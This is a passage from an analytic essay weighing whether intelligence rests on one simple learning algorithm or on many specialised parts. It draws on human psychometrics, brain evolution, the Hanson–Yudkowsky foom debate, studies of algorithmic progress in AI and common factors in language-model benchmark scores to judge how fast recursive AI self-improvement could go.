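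Like a trained model, the adult brain has many specialised parts, but the learning recipe that produced them may be fairly simple. Damage to an adult's face-recognition region therefore shows little about how hard it would be to improve that recipe.

### Why test scores rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this as one of the most replicated findings in psychology. Charles Spearman, who discovered it more than a century ago, summarised it with a single number for each person, the general factor or *g*. If *g* measured the quality of one mechanism, improving that mechanism would improve everything a person does. But test scores can correlate without such a mechanism in at least three ways.

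Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, suggested that each test draws on a random selection from a large pool of mental processes. Suppose there are 100 independent processes, each test uses 50 of them, and a person's score is the sum of their abilities in those 50. Any two tests share 25 processes on average, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. In a set of 12 tests, the chance that all 12 use a given process is only about one in 4,000. A statistician would find a strong general factor even though probably no process was common to all the tests. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, the theory implies that the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one thing, but such tests seem impossible to devise.

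Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help each other grow, an idea called mutualism. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. If two abilities start out unrelated and equally variable, and each is raised by half the other's final level, their final levels correlate at 0.8. This is a composite system in which gains in one part carry over to another, much like Burtsev's two laboratories.

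Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, holds that each test question requires several processes, some general and some specific to a field. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single process is necessary for every question. The general processes control attention, while those that keep information in mind are specific to a field. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a person can make up for a weakness in one specific process with others from the same field, but cannot make up for a weakness in a general process. The general processes are therefore bottlenecks, and improving one would raise many scores until another became the limit.

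Most researchers accept *g* as a description of test scores but still dispute what it means, according to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*. In any case, *g* is a poor guide to the structure of intelligence because it describes differences between people. If everyone had the same learning algorithm, it would contribute nothing to those differences, however important it was. So neither correlated nor separate abilities prove how many mechanisms intelligence depends on.

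Brain scans provide more direct evidence. Hanson cites a 2012 study by Adam Hampshire and colleagues for the view that many distinct modules contribute to each task, which would explain the common factor. Hampshire later worked with Soreq, Violante and others on *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* (2021), for which they scanned 60 healthy young adults doing 12 tasks from an intelligence test. They already had scores on these tasks from more than 60,000 members of the public. The scores fell into three groups: visuospatial, reasoning and verbal reasoning.

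The tasks used largely the same parts of the brain. More than half of the brain volume active in at least one task was active in nine or more. But the patterns of activity and of connections between regions differed from task to task. Soreq and colleagues trained a program on the scans of three-quarters of the participants and tested it on the rest. It identified the task correctly 74% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Tasks with closely related scores also produced more similar activity (a correlation of 0.63), much as Thomson's theory predicts.

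These results are evidence against a separate module for each task, but also against a process that works exactly the same way on everything. They fit an ensemble whose members work together in many combinations. They don't rule out a common algorithm, though, because regions that learn in the same way could specialise in different material. The number of separate abilities found also depends on which tests are used. Eich, Parker and colleagues used 12 other tasks in *Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates* (2020) and found four abilities: memory for events, reasoning, speed and vocabulary.

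### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor several million years ago. Where their DNA can be matched letter by letter, only about 1.2% of the letters differ, though the difference is larger if we count stretches that only one species has. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's has an estimated 28 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons (*The uniqueness of the human brain*), only about twice as many as the chimpanzee cortex, which has 8 billion (*The elephant brain in numbers*).

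The human brain is larger than those of other great apes but has much the same design. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the cortex has the same layers in humans as in other great apes, with the same proportions of cell types. Humans mainly have more of the repeating modules and a greater number of distinct areas. The human brain also has about the size and proportions that *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* predicts for a primate with that many neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth may explain much of the increase in size.

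A brain made of many different parts can improve a great deal through a change that adds more of every part, which bears directly on whether an explosion requires a simple structure. The extra neurons may not explain all of the improvement, though, since brains with similar anatomy could still differ in important ways in how their neurons learn.

Yudkowsky reads the evolutionary record as evidence that small changes can bring large gains in intelligence. He thinks better algorithms, more than size, separate human brains from those of our ape-like ancestors, because evolution could have enlarged the brain quickly if size were all it took. Together with those algorithms, a brain about four times as large was enough to produce human intelligence. He takes this as evidence against any theory on which steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

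He also argues that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking had little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Instead, brains grew as they improved.

Progress did not obviously slow down either. Of the three stages Yudkowsky compares, *Australopithecus* came about 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, which came about 1.8 million years before modern humans. Natural selection may have concentrated much more on brains in the later period, in which case each improvement could have been worth less. But there is a limit to how much less, because weak improvements rarely spread. A mutation that increases the number of surviving offspring by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading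 through a population of 500,000, and takes about 875 generations to do so. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to almost 9,000 generations.

This evidence is more relevant to the hard intelligence hypothesis than most histories of technology. Natural selection doesn't get better at design as the brains it produces improve, so the record shows roughly how much harder it becomes for a process of constant ability to improve a design as the design gets more advanced. The difficulty apparently didn't rise steeply on the way to human level. However, the calculation measures reproductive success, not intelligence. If people compete mainly with one another, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals can bring a large reproductive advantage even when each gain in ability is smaller than the last. Yudkowsky accepts that competition for mates could have this effect,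 but doubts that it explains much of the record.

Hanson draws a different conclusion from the similarity between human and ape brains. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces his list of reasons to doubt a sudden explosion by a single AI project. Several of them concern brains:

- Brains resemble cities or ecosystems, in which a mass of useful detail matters more than the overall architecture.
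- Human and primate brains differ only modestly, and at first the difference allowed faster innovation without directly improving performance.
- Humans outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture, which could have a threshold and so would not require a very different brain.
- Humans are bad at most mental tasks that did not matter to their ancestors.

A calculation shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each generation adds 10 units of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on 90%, the total levels off at 100 units. If it passes on 99%, the total levels off at 1,000, and if it passes on everything, the total grows forever. A small improvement in the ability to learn from others could thus determine whether a species reaches the Moon. However, Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites often support his claims less strongly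 than his flat assertions suggest.

Yudkowsky replies that culture and individual intelligence depend on each other. He thinks chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra even if scientists could copy skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's. He grants that sharing knowledge may have been a one-time gain, but doubts that a species as young as ours has already gained nearly all the benefits of sharing knowledge. Printing made a great difference long after the invention of writing. Unlike people, AIs can also copy a complete skill from one mind to another.

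Hanson's point has mixed implications for AI. A model that learns from human text starts with much of human culture, so it can't repeat the leap people made by acquiring it. But AI could make a further leap by copying skills exactly. If culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the gap is weaker evidence that small changes to a brain bring large returns, though it isn't evidence that the returns are small.

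Differences among people complicate the comparison further. Yudkowsky has argued that Einstein and an average person are so similar, compared with a mouse or a chimpanzee, that AI should pass from one to the other almost at once. Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, contrasts this with Katja Grace's finding that chess programs took about 50 years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. One explanation is that the human range is large. If a chimpanzee scored 20 on some scale, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, a project that gained 4 points a year would reach the chimpanzee in 5 years but Einstein only after 50. Alexander points out that this would be reassuring, because AI would take a long time to cross the human range, but also alarming, because evolution would have produced an enormous increase in intelligence with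 little time and few changes.

### The genome as a limit on built-in design

The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimates that the brain can store about 10 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't contain a full description of an adult brain. It has to provide rules for growth and learning, and experience must supply much of the rest. Byrnes adds that people have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to build the rest of the body.

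This is good evidence that the genetic instructions for building a brain are much shorter than a full description of the adult brain, but it leaves plenty of room for specialised design. A tenth of the genome's capacity could hold rules for 750 different brain parts at 100 kilobytes each. The small genome is therefore compatible with one learning algorithm, with 20 separate mechanisms that work together, or with several hundred inborn specialised parts. It is a strong argument only against the idea that most adult skills are encoded in the genes.

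### Two views of a simple algorithm

Byrnes and Cannell both believe that a general learning method produces most of human intelligence, yet they reach opposite conclusions about foom. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers have already found that method.

Byrnes notes that dozens of theories try to explain how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program with anything like its abilities. He expects that somebody eventually will, and that the result will need very little computation. He guesses that human-level AI could be trained from scratch with about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Once such an AI did anything impressive, he expects that 30 person-years of research or less would make it superintelligent, within two years at most and possibly within a single training run. Researchers could give it more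 neurons than a person has, run it faster, and let copies share what they learned.

In this account, AI becomes vastly more capable because people discover a simple and powerful algorithm. Recursive self-improvement might shorten the final stage, but Byrnes doesn't think a fast takeoff depends on it. His version of foom therefore depends much more on intelligence being simple than a version in which a growing number of AIs improve many parts at once.

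Critics reply that a simple core can still take years to develop. A short guide could explain the main ideas behind a language model, but today's models took many years to build. Evolution also proceeds in small steps that each have to be useful, so if the brain's method combines 20 inventions, an AI with 10 of them should already do something worthwhile. Companies would probably run such half-finished versions on huge computers long before anyone could run the finished one on a cheap machine. Byrnes answers that these early versions would do nothing that language models can't already do, so few people would notice them. Someone copying a steam engine could also have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually.

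*New Paradigms Won't Save You* questions how new the brain's method would be. The brain is a neural network, so an AI that resembled it more closely might build mostly on the same earlier methods as present models. Byrnes also argued that language models get their abilities mostly by imitating people, which would limit them to roughly what people already know. One reader replied that practice on problems with checkable answers could teach the models to solve kinds of problems that nobody can solve yet.

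Cannell thinks that AI researchers have already rediscovered the brain's method, neural networks that learn approximately by the rules of probability. Because evolution also arrived at similar solutions in several distant lineages, he considers it unlikely that a hugely better method remains. In his view, the human brain is a standard primate brain that is somewhat larger and learns for longer, and people without culture would not be much smarter than apes. Language allowed knowledge to accumulate, and he thinks a transition of that kind happens only once.

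Cannell also denies that the brain wastes much energy. Yudkowsky had estimated that it uses about half a million times the theoretical minimum for its computations. Cannell replies that a design can be far from a physical limit and still be impossible to improve without giving something up, just as a good car is far slower than light. He estimates that a brain a million times more efficient would use less energy per operation than any reliable conventional computer could. Exotic computers might reach that efficiency, but would probably be much larger, slower or more fragile.

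Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how many operations it takes to train a human-level AI. Cannell estimates 10^24 to 10^26, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's estimate. On one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, training would take about eight months by Byrnes's estimate and 30 to 3,000 years by Cannell's.

Cannell uses his figures to set a minimum time between AI generations. In 2023 he put the world's stock of top-end AI chips at under a million, enough for about 10^26 operations a day. If human-level AI takes 10^26 operations to train and each further level takes ten times as many, even an AI that seized every chip would need more than a week to train the next level. If human level takes only 10^24 operations, the AI might climb about three levels in a week. The stock of chips has grown a lot since 2023, and on these assumptions each tenfold increase allows roughly one more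 level per week.

One reader objected that if brains were already efficient before humans appeared, Cannell's reasoning would also seem to show that no primate could ever pull far ahead of the others, though humans did. Cannell can answer that culture made the difference, but then he needs a reason to think that AI has no comparable advantage. The ability to be copied exactly is an obvious candidate. Efficiency also depends on the constraints. The brain runs on roughly 10 watts and has to fit through the birth canal, while a data centre can use millions of times as much power.

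Another reader described a slower process, in which artificial researchers improve their own software and mostly adjust existing models instead of training new ones. Cannell agreed with much of this, though he expected large training runs to remain important. A third reader thought that such a process could make AI about 100 times more capable in 6 to 12 months. Cannell argues against a foom that takes hours or days, and his argument is much weaker against one that takes a year.

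## Whether AI advances come from a few large ideas or many small ones

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about whether AI researchers have already found the main idea behind human intelligence. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a more basic disagreement about whether a few ideas could matter that much. They debated it on a shared blog in late 2008 and again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street.

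Both expected machines to eventually do most of the world's thinking. Hanson thought it quite likely that the economy would then grow much faster, but he doubted that the growth would be local. He argued against a scenario in which a small team with ordinary computers writes a program that knows almost nothing at first and overtakes the rest of the world within weeks. His arguments are therefore mainly about whether one team could leap ahead, and they are weaker against an explosion that involves the whole industry.

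### Architecture and content

The two men used "architecture" to mean the general design of a mind, and "content" to mean the facts, routines and special methods that fill it. Hanson thought content mattered more, and he compared brains to cities to explain why. The land in and around New York was worth an estimated $5.5 trillion in 2002, though nobody fully understands why the city works so well and much of its layout dates from the time of horses and typewriters. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because a city's value comes from many people doing many specific things. Nobody expects a theorist to discover a deep theory of cities and use it to build one that outcompetes all the others, and Hanson saw no better reason to expect the equivalent for minds.

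Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, this team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, since most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the team failed to take off because its loop of improvement was too weak, since better tools did not improve the brains of the people who used them.

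At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed "about ten more insights" to build a general intelligence. He meant insights as large as Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of cause and effect. He was sure the number was neither one nor a thousand, and thought it was probably below a hundred. He admitted that this was largely intuition, formed by comparing what cognitive scientists already understood with what they did not. Once a program could learn well enough, he expected it to get its knowledge by reading the internet.

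The number of ideas matters because it determines how far ahead a team can get with one secret idea. Suppose better ideas could make AI about 59,000 times more efficient. If the gain comes from ten equally good ideas, each one triples efficiency, so a team with one secret idea is three times as efficient as its rivals. If the gain comes from a thousand such ideas, each raises efficiency by about 1.1%, and a team needs a hundred secret ideas for the same lead.

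### Hanson's evidence for small steps

Robin Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by a group that studies the future of AI, he gives several reasons to think progress is usually not very lumpy. Citations are distributed similarly in every academic field, and the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of them. Studies of innovation find that most of it consists of small advances. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Large ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work.

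He expects intelligence to follow the same pattern. General tools are rarer than specific ones, and the specific ones provide most of the value, so he thinks a mind needs many tools, each useful for a range of tasks but not for everything.

Hanson applies this to AI research in *The Age of Em*, in a list of arguments that Muehlhauser reproduces. He argues that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI, that proposals for new architectures were becoming rarer, and that better hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms. He adds that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work.

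He cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace for the point about hardware. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace looked at several decades of progress in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, and found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. The algorithmic gains were fairly smooth from year to year. Grace warned that the estimates were probably optimistic, because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

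The evidence from citations is weaker than it looks, because citations measure how much attention an idea receives. A paper whose method saves 2% of the computing power can have as many citations as one whose method saves 99%. The records of locomotives and algorithms are better evidence because they measure performance directly. But smooth progress in these records could still come from a single large idea whose benefits arrived gradually.

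Lumpiness also affects forecasts. If human-level AI required one great discovery that would take 200 years on average, it would have about a 0.5% chance of arriving in any given year, including the next. If it required thousands of small steps and researchers had completed half of them in 70 years, human-level AI would be very unlikely within the next five years. Hanson held the second view and expected human-level AI to take at least a century, which now looks far too long. An argument against sudden leaps does not imply long timelines, because smooth progress can still be fast.

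Hanson also told AI Impacts that he could change his mind if he saw single large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

A possible example is AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017, two years before that interview, and which Yudkowsky also cited against Chollet. DeepMind's first AlphaGo used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, and learned partly from human experts' games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and began with only the rules.

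During its three days of play against itself, the program improved by a simple loop. In each position, it looked ahead through possible continuations, using the network to decide which to explore. This search usually found better moves than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to suggest those better moves immediately and to predict the winner more accurately. The next search started from better guesses and found still better moves.

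Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this against Hanson for three reasons:

- **Content.** People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries. The program used none of it and played better than the versions that did.
- **Isolation.** On Hanson's view, a single laboratory should not get far ahead, because it needs components that many other companies develop. DeepMind got far ahead with a simple system and mostly existing ideas.
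- **Speed.** In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. This happened without any AI redesigning itself.

Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed world in which a program can create its own experience. But he argued that even a narrow program should not have improved as AlphaGo Zero did if progress had to be slow and specific to each field.

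Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, general tools exist. Computer scientists have had superhuman methods of sorting lists for decades, and linear regression predicts better than people do in many fields. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool and expected researchers to find others, but he doubted that any one of them would be the last one needed. In his experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complications is the main difficulty. He thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, and AlphaGo Zero was not broad.

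The program is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since a better design replaced much human content. But Hanson's view allowed for this in one narrow field. A reader who leaned towards Hanson proposed a better test, which was whether AI systems would keep gaining abilities over many years without becoming more complex. Language models have since provided something close to that test.

### The Bitter Lesson and language models

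In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that for 70 years researchers had kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held progress back. General methods that could use increasing computing power eventually won by a wide margin. In chess, deep search beat programs full of human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision and Go followed a similar course.

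Sutton's lesson counts against Hanson's idea that people would have to supply an AI's content piece by piece. It also counts against Yudkowsky's hope for deep insights into how thinking works, because the most successful methods were fairly crude and needed enormous amounts of computation. Sutton thought that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should build only the general methods that can discover this complexity. This is close to the distinction between a short learning recipe and a complicated trained model.

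The clearest test of hand-built content was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered common-sense facts into a database. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a 1980s program that modified some of its own rules, and concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible and admired the size of Cyc's collection. Yudkowsky thought the project was hopeless. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol to see what the program could still do. He said the chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Cyc would know almost nothing about the real world. Hanson objected that a person who had to use random symbols for every word couldn't hold a conversation either.

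Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores both men's predictions from the debate, notes that Cyc now reportedly contains 25 million hand-built rules and facts, yet modern language models are far more capable and do not need them. These models also pass a version of Yudkowsky's test, because they receive words as arbitrary numbers and learn how the words are related from the text alone.

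On several other questions, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* favours Hanson:

- **Computing power.** Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a human one. Most of the progress since 2012 has needed vastly more computing power.
- **Sharing.** Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have such different designs that an improvement in one would rarely help another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had with cars. Nearly all leading models now use the same basic architecture, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech.
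- **Human content.** AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II did, and language models learn from a large part of everything people have written.

The last point is debatable. Language models depend on human content, as Hanson would expect, but nobody had to enter it in a special form. One general method extracts it from ordinary text, much as Yudkowsky had imagined an AI reading the internet. Yudkowsky has since said that GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even he had argued for, and that Hanson's view implied that something like it should not exist. The scoring found no clear prediction of this kind in the original debate. It also notes that a design based on few insights can still be complex, as rockets are.

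Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements to GPT-3, which seems to fit Hanson's view. A reader of the scoring replied that the first system to reach a new level often contains many makeshift fixes, and that later systems reach the same level with simpler code. Counting the changes in a product therefore doesn't show how many were necessary. To find out, researchers have to remove changes and measure how much performance drops.

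### Where the gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible.

The researchers started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the method of adjusting the weights or the method of marking word order, and measured how much computation the network needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network, rather than the 21.7 times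 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so the researchers trained networks of several sizes to see whether some improvements matter more at a larger scale. An older kind of network, the LSTM, processes a text word by word and carries a summary forward. A transformer can use all the earlier words directly and learn which ones matter. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8 times at one level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. The benefit of the smaller changes since 2017 barely grew with scale.

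Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the credit in the table is proportional to its logarithm. For example, two tenfold gains that combine into a hundredfold gain each get half the credit.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
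| A better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The second change corrected a mistaken recommendation, made by researchers at OpenAI in 2020, that developers spend most of any extra computation on larger networks. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that network size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate.

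So two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and many small improvements that they didn't test could account for some of the difference. But even if small improvements account for all of it, the two large changes would still account for more than two-thirds of the gain in the earlier estimate.

These figures are extrapolated a long way, from networks with at most 29 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The two changes still account for most of the improvement when the researchers vary the key difference between the trends by 25% in either direction, but the exact multipliers could change a lot. LSTMs, the older design, may look worse than they are because nobody has tuned them at a large scale as carefully as transformers. The experiments also leave out better data and everything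 since 2023, including training models to reason at length, which another study estimates is equivalent to about ten times the pretraining computation.

The transformer is still a good candidate for what Hanson asked for as evidence, a single innovation that made a big difference. It appeared in 2017, a year after he wrote that architecture had mattered only modestly. He could reply that the transformer combined several earlier inventions, and that the number of ideas depends on how one divides them. But most of those inventions did much less on their own.

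The results also show how a large idea can produce smooth progress. Suppose an idea doubles efficiency in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles again with every tenfold increase in computing power. At a million times the computing power, the advantage is 128-fold. According to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the computing power used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a millionfold increase would take about ten years. Someone who measured only the efficiency of each year's best models would see steady gains and might credit them to many small discoveries, although there had been only one. This weakens Hanson's inference that smooth progress comes from small ideas, but it supports his doubts about a sudden leap.

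### Whether one team can pull ahead

Even with a large idea, a team might not get far ahead without many computers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning came from training computation, from progress that all developers shared, and from methods specific to one developer.

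Among the best-performing models, computation explained 80 to 90% of the performance. The top model's computation grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress had the effect of only a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Yet some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, mostly with smaller models. For the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed, modest score, training computation fell 50-fold.

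Secret methods therefore exist, and some are very valuable, but they have mostly helped developers make cheap models that match what larger ones could already do. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to computing power. They assume that a developer's advantage is the same at every scale, so their estimates could be wrong for a secret idea whose benefits, like the transformer's, appear mainly in very large models. Such an idea would help the companies with the most computing power, not the small team in a basement that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about.

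A small team might not recognise such an idea. If an improvement shows its value only at a large scale, it will look ordinary or even harmful in a small experiment. Developers therefore test changes at several sizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a "scaling ladder", a series of training runs of increasing size. The developers try every proposed change to the pretraining recipe on the ladder and calculate how much computation the old recipe would have needed for the same result. If the old recipe needs 10% more, the change has an efficiency of 1.1. They keep a change only if it helps reliably across the sizes, doesn't make training unstable, and doesn't worsen results on other tests.

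Hanson would expect a mature technology to improve this way, through many small changes that each have to pass a test. This pattern is also compatible with the finding that a few changes provide most of the gain, since developers can't tell in advance which proposals will produce large gains.

### Large ideas without an explosion, and the reverse

Even if Yudkowsky was right that a few ideas account for most of what makes AI work, an explosion doesn't follow, because people may already have found them. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same further improvement, worth a constant factor of two. The algorithms seem to get about 63% better every year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but they don't improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The apparent growth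 comes from one idea in 2017, the transformer, and from ever larger computers. An AI that took over the research would already have that idea and couldn't discover it again.

Nobody knows how many ideas of that size remain. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, because small improvements have added up to so little. If so, progress might be slow until someone finds the next architecture, and an AI researcher would speed up progress mainly by finding it sooner.

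A new idea could also arrive before there are enough computers to exploit it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two models. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the computation used in training, so algorithms a thousand times better make AI a thousand times more capable. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only until they reach a limit set by the available computation. If that limit is twice the present quality, a thousandfold improvement at first brings only a twofold gain, and the rest requires more computers. Real progress probably lies between the two. But forecasters who estimate the speed of an explosion from past gains in efficiency usually assume the first model, which makes a fast explosion driven by software look easier than it may be.

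A fast explosion could also come from many small ideas. A thousand improvements of 1% each would multiply efficiency by about 21,000 if they didn't overlap, which is nearly the whole gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. A research community that found ten a month would need more than eight years to find them all, while a large population of AI researchers that found ten a day would need 100 days. No single improvement would look like a breakthrough, and many teams could share the work, as Hanson expected. The pace would depend on how quickly the AIs could find useful changes and how many training runs they needed to test them.

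## Whether an AI that improves at one kind of task improves at others

If intelligence is compact, an AI that gets better at one kind of task should also get better at most others, since one algorithm does them all. If it is an ensemble, most gains should stay in the field where they arose. These predictions are easier to test in language models than in brains. Researchers can give many models the same tests and see whether the scores rise together, or train a model on one subject and measure how its performance in others changes. They can also look inside the trained network for the procedures it uses.

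### A common factor in test scores

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. To look for a common factor, researchers put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns, called the first component, that accounts for the most variation between models. With ten benchmarks, the first component would explain about 10% of the variation if the benchmarks were unrelated, and 73% if every pair correlated at 0.7.

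Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explains about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model that is good at graduate-level science questions tends to be good at programming and mathematics too. When Epoch compared the components with those found in random data of the same shape, only one other component stood out, and only barely. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

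Epoch AI found that scores on benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as strongly (median 0.68) as scores on benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79). If each field depended mostly on a separate skill, the gap should be much wider.

Several studies from 2026 give the common factor an even larger share:

- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70%, with up to three components larger than chance would produce.
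- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% for 83 models in six kinds of creative work, so the factor isn't limited to questions with one right answer.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. But he also found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

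These percentages depend on the choice of models, benchmarks and method. Principal component analysis covers all the variation in scores, including noise that affects a single benchmark, while factor analysis covers only the variation that benchmarks share. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses both. The first principal component explains 79.4% of all the variation. In the factor analysis, the largest of three factors accounts for 74.5% of the shared variation, and another accounts for about 22%. So one general capability plus noise doesn't fully explain the scores, at least on that set of benchmarks.

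### Why the common factor is ambiguous

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all.

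AI models' skills can share a strong common factor even if practice at one skill never improves another. Suppose ten skills are unrelated in this way, but each new generation of models is better at all of them. If differences between generations make up 80% of the variation in each skill, any two skills correlate at 0.8. The first principal component then explains 82% of the variation, about as much as in the 2026 studies.

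Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores are more highly correlated when the data cover a long period, because models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task. Greater computing power has a similar effect, since a larger training run improves prediction of every kind of text at once. A common factor can therefore appear in AI benchmark scores without a common mechanism, as it can in human test scores.

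Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which might be better evidence because the spending would be wasteful if skills carried over freely. But they might buy the material and still get a lot of transfer. Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. However, outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it.

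### Training on one subject

Changing one thing and seeing what else changes is more informative. Most such experiments use reinforcement learning, which is practice with a reward for success.

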